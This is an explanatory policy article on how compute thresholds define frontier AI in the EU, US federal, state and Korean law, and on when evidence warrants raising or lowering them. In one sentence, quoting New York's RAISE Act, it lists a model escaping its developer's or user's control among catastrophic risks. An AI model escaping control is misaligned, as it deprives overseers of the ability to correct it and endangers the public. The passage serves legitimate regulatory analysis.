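# How legal and technical definitions of frontier AI should be revised when evidence contradicts them

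## What counts as frontier AI under current law?

Frontier AI usually means the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, and people use them for thousands of unrelated tasks. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that apply only to these models. The rules typically require developers to assess dangerous abilities, publish plans for managing those abilities, and report serious incidents. Such rules need a test for which models count, so that developers can tell whether the rules apply to them and regulators can show that they do.

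Most of the tests count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. This count is a proxy for the model's danger, which is hard to measure directly, and such proxies become less accurate over time. The law is under-inclusive if better training methods produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and over-inclusive if a harmless model exceeds it. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the definition. In California, the Department of Technology must give the state legislature its first recommendations on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027.

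### Training compute

An AI model of this kind consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model tokens (pieces of text, each about the size of a short word), compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that process, including later fine-tuning where a law counts it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part.

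A rule of thumb gives the total from two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule fits models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them, the count should include only the active parameters.

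Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on about 42 trillion tokens would reach the American threshold. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would exceed it, because that quadruples the compute to 1.44 × 10^26.

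FLOP is an amount of computation, but people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, gives the example of a chip that runs for a week. FLOP per second measures how fast the chip works, and FLOP measures the total work it does that week. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* both make this mistake, describing the unit as operations per second. If that were right, the 10^26 threshold would be a speed far beyond any existing computer, and the laws would cover nothing.

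### Why lawmakers chose compute

Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so a law can attach duties to the training itself, such as security against theft of the model. Heim points out that companies already make this estimate because a leading training run occupies tens of thousands of chips. Compute is also a single number, whereas benchmark scores go out of date and the quality of training data has too many dimensions to put on one scale.

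All of that depends on training compute being related to what a model can do. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and performance, and for years a bigger training run was the most dependable way to get a better model. This also makes a compute threshold harder to evade than a benchmark threshold. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, but might lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Heim adds that a cloud provider could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

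The compute test also exempts developers with small budgets, because training costs rise roughly in proportion to compute. Heim assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a large run, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $125 million, before salaries and failed experiments. No university laboratory would cross that threshold by accident. This protection weakens over time because the price of computing keeps falling.

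In Heim's account, crossing a compute threshold brings closer scrutiny of a model, and that scrutiny, rather than compute alone, should determine what further rules the model needs. Some complaints about compute thresholds are really about laws that make too much depend on crossing them.

### The chain of proxies

Compute serves as a proxy for capability, which in turn serves as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built from nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

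The link between training compute and capability can fail, and so can the link between capability and harm. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. The second link is weaker from the start, since the harm a capable model does depends on who can access it, what safeguards it has and what else an attacker needs. A threshold that decides who owes legal duties also gives developers a reason to aim at it, and under Goodhart's law a measure loses its value once people have such a reason.

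American state laws define both the harm they aim to prevent and the models they cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. But the Act's definition of a frontier model mentions none of this. It includes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excludes those below that threshold, regardless of whether they could do any of these things.

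### Inputs, capabilities, developers

A definition of frontier AI can depend on what went into the model, what the model can do, or who made it. The input is usually compute, though some texts add others. The general description of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required at least tens of billions of parameters but was otherwise largely about capability. It covered models that show, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that threaten security, such as making it easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. A model met the description even if its developer had added safeguards against such use. A capability definition tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but a developer cannot apply it without testing the model and making a judgment.

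So the order added a second definition for its reporting duties, based only on compute. This definition was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

Whether a law joins its criteria with "or" or "and" matters as much as which criteria it picks. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used "or" in an early version and "and" in the final one. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. The final version covered a model above 10^26 operations only if it *also* cost more than $100 million to train. (It set a separate, lower threshold for models made by fine-tuning a covered one.) At 2024 prices the cost test excluded nothing, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million.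 As training methods improved, the May version would have extended to capable models that cost less to train. The final version would have stopped covering some large models as computing got cheaper.

Tests applied to the developer are mostly based on its spending or revenue. New York's law, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains much of the larger one's ability) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced both tests with California's, which is more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. CSIS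 suggests that legislators dropped the distillation clause because other techniques might also produce small, powerful models that it would not cover. The criticism is fair, but it is an odd reason to delete the clause, because without it small distilled models are outside the law too.

### The definitions side by side

| Law | Test | Legal role of the number | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023; revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Necessary and sufficient for the reporting duties, pending rules from the Department of Commerce | Notify the federal government of training activity; share results of safety tests |
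| EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51 | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | A rebuttable presumption; not necessary | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Necessary, and sufficient for a foundation model; the heavier duties also need revenue above $500 million | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework |
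| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Same as California | Same as California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since 22 January 2026) | At least 10^26 FLOP in the draft decree | Unsettled, because accounts of the final decree conflict | Risk management plan and user protection over the system's life |

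Unlike the other definitions, the European one uses a compute threshold as a shortcut to a separate capability test. A general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its parameters, data, benchmark results and number of users. The capability standard rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

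The tier below this one requires only technical documentation and a copyright policy. According to CSIS, it starts at 10^23 FLOP, a figure that comes from Commission guidance and not from the Act itself.

The three American state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. In New York and California, a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training and *intends* to use that much computing power, so the status begins before the run ends. A test that required a finished model could hardly apply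 this early. The laws count later modifications that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", and that phrase is open to dispute. On a literal reading, a firm that lightly adapts another company's giant model might have a frontier model of its own.

Only a foundation model can qualify, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A narrow model trained on genetic or protein sequences would probably not meet that definition, however much compute it used. The federal order set a compute threshold for such models a thousand times lower than its general one, but the states did not adopt the lower threshold.

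Crossing 10^26 brings a fairly light set of duties. In New York a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million counts as a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, include summaries of its risk assessments in each release report, and send the state a summary on the internal use of its models, by default every three months. Only large frontier developers face New York's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In California, too, the duties on release reports and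 incidents depend on compute alone, while the framework is required only above the revenue line. CSIS describes the California test as covering only models whose developer passes that line, which is accurate for the framework but too narrow for release reports and incidents.

California's version is the oldest of the three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its main requirements as a published framework, more openness about how developers define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and incident reports. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the framework and transparency duties, starting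 on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

South Korea's threshold is the least certain. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry's notice of the draft decree under the Act set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). But according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the decree that the president signed on 21 January 2026 left out the drafted provisions on safety and on providers' obligations. The International Trade Administration's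 *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms that the Act and a decree took effect the next day, but not whether the decree kept the threshold.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The order states a figure of 10^26 and Article 51 states 10^25, but neither gives a reason or a calculation for the figure. The best evidence for what the drafters had in mind is how these figures compared with the compute used to train models at the time.

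In October 2023 the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold was about five times higher, so no model then on the market met it. In April 2024 Heim wrote that there was still no publicly known model that did, and he described the order's requirements as designed to capture future developments. The threshold for biological models was lower, and one model already appeared to exceed it. It was presumably set lower because sequence models are far smaller than chatbots and more closely connected to one particular danger.

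European negotiators were working on their own chapter about frontier models at around the same time, and CSIS reports that the American figure became a benchmark for them. They set their threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which covered the leading models of the time, GPT-4 and, by later outside estimates, Google's Gemini Ultra. The American threshold was set for the models that would succeed them. American states then copied the federal figure into statute, and the Korean ministry cited it when explaining its own choice.

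This history limits the numbers' authority. Both are round powers of ten. When the order set 10^26, no publicly known model of that size existed, so the drafters cannot have relied on public tests showing that danger begins there. They were guessing where the next generation of models would be. That was reasonable in 2023, and it means a later legislature could move the line without overturning a scientific finding.

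By May 2026, CSIS, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, had counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It concludes that only two companies, xAI and OpenAI, would meet the state laws' combined test of compute and revenue. That conclusion is uncertain because, as Heim notes, developers have become less willing to publish their training compute, so outsiders have estimates for some models and nothing for others. A model's absence from the count is therefore weak evidence that it falls below the threshold.

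## What evidence shows that a compute threshold has stopped working?

A compute threshold can cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. The first failure is easier to check because anyone with a list of models can count how many exceed the threshold. Showing that a threshold misses dangerous models requires knowing both what a model can do and how much compute was used to train it. Outsiders can test what most leading models can do, but they usually have to guess the training compute, which weakens nearly all the evidence on this question.

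### Model counts

Epoch AI has published the fullest public count of models that meet the European threshold. Its staff reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, then searched leaderboards and the model repository Hugging Face for others. They found 33 models announced up to mid-2025 that used at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute. They believed another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule out that some had reached it.

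Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch's "high-precision" label. Ten are speculative, and eight of those have no figure. When a developer had disclosed too little about a language model, Epoch's staff often estimated its compute from its benchmark scores. They used models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then read off the compute that matched the other model's scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could have used 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

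The same uncertainty affects the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but CSIS, using Epoch's figures in 2026, counted it among the three models above 10^26. CSIS left out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although Epoch's speculative estimate for that model is 1.5 × 10^26. So whether these two models would meet the compute test in American state law depends on which estimate is used.

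The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covers too many models at 33. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines the category by comparison with the most advanced models, and 33 models can hardly all be among those. The 33 include Inflection-2, from 2023, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is fifty times the threshold.

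The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. They warned that the threshold might soon stop being appropriate. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, so the assumption still held in mid-2025. It looked less likely to hold by April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

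The number of models above the threshold is much weaker evidence about the American laws. These laws are meant to cover models that could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, however many such models there are. If two hundred models could each help a novice build a biological weapon, a definition that covered all two hundred would be working. To show that the laws cover too many models, someone would have to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and find that many of them lack the dangerous abilities.

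The best-known forecast of how many models will pass 10^26 is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It first projects the largest training run of each future year from the cost of the biggest computing cluster, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the length of a run. It then assumes that the pattern since 2010 will continue, with a few models each year coming close to the largest run and most using far less computing. Finally, it projects the number of notable models per year (those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important) and counts how many would pass 10^26 in each of three scenarios.

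| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The forecast range is wide, but even the conservative scenario has dozens of models above the threshold by 2030. In tests on past years, the method predicted fairly well up to five years ahead. The forecast is sensitive to the assumed pattern of smaller models, and taking that pattern from one unusual year instead of another can change the count by a factor of two. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything later trained from it as one model, so a regulator who counted each modified version separately would get a higher number.

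So far, fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP than were forecast. The median scenario had about ten by the start of 2026, but CSIS found three in May. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, yet Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch knows of. Either growth has slowed or companies have stopped revealing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Over-inclusion has therefore been observed at 10^25 but is still only a forecast at 10^26.

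If growth continues, the fixed thresholds will be far below the compute used by the largest models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times the compute of today's largest. A thousand times Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP, or five thousand times the American threshold.

### The same ability for less compute

As model designs, data and training methods improve, a given ability takes less compute to reach, so a law with a fixed compute threshold no longer covers some new models that are just as capable as the earlier ones it covered.

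Researchers agree on the direction, but their estimates of the speed vary widely. Epoch's forecast cites estimates of the fall ranging from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 5.3 a year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts it at roughly a factor of two to six. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

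If the compute needed to match a model trained at the threshold falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months |

At the slow end of the range, a legislature could revisit the threshold every few years with little harm, but at the fast end, the threshold would be out of date before most bills became law.

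The top figure, however, cannot be a steady rate for general ability. If the compute needed for a given ability had fallen sixtyfold in each of the three years since the American executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 5 × 10^20 now, a reduction by a factor of 216,000. At the chip price and speed used earlier to cost a large training run, that is less than $600 of computing, and nobody can train such a model for that amount. A sixtyfold rate might still describe a short period or one particular skill. A threefold rate gives a believable figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

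Some of the spread probably arises because researchers define "the same ability" differently. It can mean predicting text equally well or getting the same score on a maths test, and progress on a test can be much faster if developers train with that kind of test in mind. The estimates also depend on whose compute researchers compare. The first company to reach some level of ability has to work out how, while a company that arrives a year later can use published methods and perhaps train on the leader's outputs, so its saving in compute will be larger than the general improvement in algorithms.

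This catch-up rate seems the more relevant of the two for a legal threshold, because the first model with a dangerous ability will probably be a very large one that the law already covers. The models that fall below the threshold will mostly come from developers that catch up later.

Epoch's test of its own estimates illustrates how much individual models vary. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its benchmark scores, above the threshold. DeepSeek-V2 used 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Meta's largest Llama 3 model scored like one trained with about two-thirds of the compute it actually used. None of these results involves a test of dangerous abilities, so they show only that models trained with similar compute can perform quite differently.

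Better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper, but only better algorithms change what a given amount of training compute can produce. Heim therefore calls it misplaced to treat cheaper hardware as evidence that a compute threshold has stopped working, though people sometimes do, and Article 51 itself names better hardware efficiency as a reason to adjust the threshold. Cheaper chips let more developers exceed the threshold, which affects over-inclusion and who has to comply.

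There is an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to use the model counts and the efficiency estimates together. As algorithms improve, models just above 10^26 become more capable too, so the claim that the threshold covers too many harmless models gets weaker. The counts suggest that 10^26 will soon cover a crowd, while the efficiency estimates suggest that the crowd will be a dangerous one and that more dangerous models will exist below it. (Which way the number should then move is a separate question.)

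### Compute spent after training

Training compute is a good guide to ability only if ability comes mostly from training. Since late 2024, developers have got large gains from inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make many attempts from which a program picks the best or most common. Ellis-Mohr and his co-authors built a mathematical model of this process that reproduces a pattern seen in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute per question raises accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

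No compute threshold now in force counts the compute a model uses at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU AI Act nor the revoked American executive order mentions inference. It suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction illustrates how large the gap could be but isn't a measurement. Even if the true reduction were only tenfold, a threshold based on training compute would still miss some very capable systems.

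The American state laws count the extra reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, but not the compute used afterwards to produce each answer. Caputo (2025) finds the EU position less clear, arguing in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that Article 51's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

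Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs (the long first stage of training on general text). GPT-4.5, released that February, seemed to confirm those reports. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found it disappointing, and scepticism about scaling was growing inside AI companies. GPT-5, released that August, was clearly better, though outside estimates suggest that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

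OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months after GPT-4.5, and the newer model was more capable but probably needed less training compute. If so, a law with a compute threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 was imprecise. It also covers only one pair of models. Transformer argues that the race to scale up pretraining is not over, in which case GPT-5 may turn out to be a pause in a trend that continues.

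A second, less noticed piece of evidence comes from how Epoch estimates training compute. In earlier models, test scores and compute had moved together closely enough that compute could be estimated from scores. Epoch's staff refused to do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the usual relationship might not hold for them.

Much of the available data cannot be used to test whether compute still predicts ability, because researchers estimated the models' compute from their test scores. Those estimates would match the scores even if compute no longer predicted ability. Testing the relationship requires models whose compute is known independently, and few leading models now qualify.

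Anyone who wants to count inference compute instead has to choose between the total and the amount used per task. The amount per task is the one that bears on a model's ability, because a popular weak model can use far more inference compute in total than a powerful one with few users. Ellis-Mohr et al. cite a figure from Google that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy in 2019–2021, but that figure predates reasoning models and mostly reflects how many people were using the products.

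This undermines thresholds only up to a point. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes a very large amount of inference, only people with access to large clusters can get it. That would rule out a lone attacker with a few chips, at least until inference becomes cheap enough.

### Models made from other models

A developer can also get a capable model by starting from someone else's, mainly through distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a much smaller model on its outputs. Under the American state laws, the first is a frontier model. The second, judged on its own training compute, is not, however much ability it has inherited. If a different company makes the second model, that company might have no duties at all.

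The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* mentions other methods besides distillation that compress a large model or reuse its parts. The think tank concludes that two models with identical abilities may end up under different rules. This gap follows directly from how the laws define training compute, but nobody seems to have measured how often it occurs or how much dangerous ability survives the process. The knowledge a small model loses could be the specialist knowledge an attacker would need, or it could be irrelevant to the attacker.

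DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became widely known in January 2025, was the case that got officials' attention. It said it had built its model for a fraction of what its rivals spent and without access to the same computing power. It made its reasoning model, R1, by further training an earlier model, V3. No DeepSeek model is among the 33 models Epoch lists.

A few months later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged both failures. According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, he said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He also said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and other indicators of ability should supplement it.

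DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it may seem. The company's cost claims don't establish how much compute it used, since cheaper chips or electricity, or leaving out earlier experiments, can also lower the reported figure. And if the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, some developer was bound to match the leading 2023 models with a fraction of their compute by early 2025. DeepSeek was a widely known example of this efficiency trend, which would have justified the Commission's review without it.

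### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Most of these objections predate the evidence. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, she argued that thresholds are shortsighted because they leave out improvements made when a model is used (at inference), and that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and more compute need not mean more risk. She was early and largely right about inference. Her claim about instability has also held up, if a "stable" relationship means that a given number of operations should produce the same ability year after year.

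Her opponents mostly accept this but disagree about what follows from it. Heim wants a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny. Pistillo and co-authors, in Ansari's account, defend thresholds as a practical tool that needs to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. On this view a threshold is a first filter, which can be useful even if it is quite inaccurate about risk, provided that the next stage is accurate.

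I think the defenders have the better of this argument as a point of principle, but it protects some laws more than others.

Europe's rules provide some second stage after the compute threshold, since rebuttal can remove a model above it and designation can add one below it. The American state laws have neither procedure, so testing cannot change a model's status under them. Hooker's critique therefore applies almost fully to these laws, although their duties for smaller developers are light enough that wrongly covering a model imposes little burden.

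If a compute threshold serves as a filter for later testing, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than including a harmless one, because the missed model never reaches the testing stage. Including harmless models mainly adds cost and work for the regulator's staff, provided that later testing can clear them.

### Refutation and noise

A single surprising model is usually weak evidence that a compute threshold has stopped working. Epoch's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are typically wrong by a factor of two and sometimes by a factor of five. A strong model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore almost no evidence against a threshold of 10^26, because its true compute may already be above the threshold. High benchmark scores are also weak evidence, since benchmarks have flaws and few of them measure dangerous abilities.

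A single model can still be decisive evidence if the facts about it are firm enough. Suppose independent testers found that a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and its developer's records confirmed that training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This would prove that New York's definition misses a model of the kind the law is about, though 10^26 could still be the right number for most models. In Europe, the Commission could deal with such a model by designation. No public case yet meets this standard.

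Evidence of a trend is harder to dismiss, because errors about individual models tend to cancel out. Even the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, 1.8 times a year, implies that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen almost sixfold since October 2023. A fixed threshold therefore no longer separates the same abilities as when the drafters chose it, and the remaining dispute is about the size of the change. Such a trend is a reason to change the number but keep using compute as the measure.

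Compute itself would be a poor measure of capability if models trained with more of it were no longer generally more capable than others of the same generation. Efficiency gains alone would not show this. If every developer needs only a third of last year's compute to get the same results, the new model trained with more compute should still be more capable than one trained with less. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 gives a hint that this may no longer hold, and a dozen such pairs from different companies, with confirmed compute, would be strong evidence. Researchers could make these comparisons now if developers disclosed the training compute of their leading models.

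## Should an outdated compute threshold be raised or lowered?

Whether an outdated compute threshold should be raised or lowered depends on the law's purpose. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. A legislature that started from the American figure of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 could now justify multiplying it by 25 for the first purpose or dividing it by 27 for the second.

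Winter and Bullock, in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, describe the choice between raising and lowering an outdated compute threshold as a dilemma for regulators. Over time, more developers can afford to exceed the threshold, while the models below it become more capable. Raising the threshold exempts some developers but also more of the capable models, and lowering it brings more of both under regulation.

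*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises lawmakers to state the goal clearly and design the threshold to fit it. This is hard with laws already in force, because their wording can suggest two different goals. The word "frontier" in the American state laws suggests a small group at the leading edge. But the same laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which do not depend on how a model compares with other models.

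### Two calculations from 10^26

To hold the threshold at a fixed level of danger, divide it by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, once for each year that has passed. From October 2023 to October 2026 that gives

new threshold = 10^26 ÷ r^3

where r is that yearly gain.

To keep the threshold at a fixed distance from the frontier, it can be set at a constant multiple of the largest known training run. In October 2023 the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, five times GPT-4's 2 × 10^25. The same multiple of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, the largest published estimate as of September 2025, would put the threshold at 2.5 × 10^27.

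| What stays fixed | Assumption | New threshold (FLOP) | Cost of that much computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of danger | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| Level of danger | 6 times a year | 4.6 × 10^23 | $580,000 |
| Level of danger | 16 times a year | 2.4 × 10^22 | $30,000 |
| Distance from the frontier | Five times the largest known run | 2.5 × 10^27 | $3.1 billion |

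The three rates lie within the range of published estimates, and the costs assume the same chip price and speed as the estimate of about $125 million for a run of 10^26 operations. At the fastest rate, the law would cover anyone with a small research grant. The fixed-distance threshold would cover no publicly known model.

The fixed-danger calculation assumes that danger began at 10^26 in 2023, which no public test had shown. If it began at 10^27, all three results should be ten times higher. The calculation is also sensitive to r, since doubling it from 3 to 6 divides the answer by eight. And r mostly describes general performance, so the compute needed for a model to help build a weapon might fall at quite a different rate.

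Heim estimated in 2024 that improvements made after training could add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. He and Leonie Koessler later suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for such future improvements. That would lower the threefold result from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^23.

The fixed-distance calculation depends on knowing the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. It also fails when a regulator applies it repeatedly, because a new model counts only if it uses more than five times the compute of the largest model at the last update. Between GPT-4's release and Grok 4's, the largest known run grew about fourfold a year, so growing fivefold took about fourteen months. At that rate, a regulator who updated the threshold every year would raise it before any model passed it, and the law would never cover anything. Models have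 passed 10^26 only because nobody raised that threshold. A threshold that follows the frontier therefore has to be set at or below the compute of the largest run.

### Efficiency spreads old abilities and helps create new ones

Both calculations describe something real, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. In their model, a developer's money buys a number of operations that depends on hardware prices, and those operations produce a level of performance that depends on algorithms:

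performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets benefit too. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described the same two effects earlier for training data.

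Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the compute needed falls threefold each year. Three developers have fixed training budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest developer has the ability now, the middle one gets it in about two years, and the smallest gets it in a little over six. But by the time the middle developer catches up, the largest can train a model that would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. That model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before.

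Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and have kept their best methods to themselves, which widens their lead. Publishing or stealing a model's parameters eliminates that lead at once.

The gap also closes if performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and his co-authors give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Better algorithms can hardly help the leader, but they still help everyone else catch up. Some dangerous abilities might have a similar ceiling. Once a model can give a novice all the help needed to make a known pathogen, a better model adds little to that danger, and the concern shifts to the developers catching up. A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt them just as they acquired the ability.

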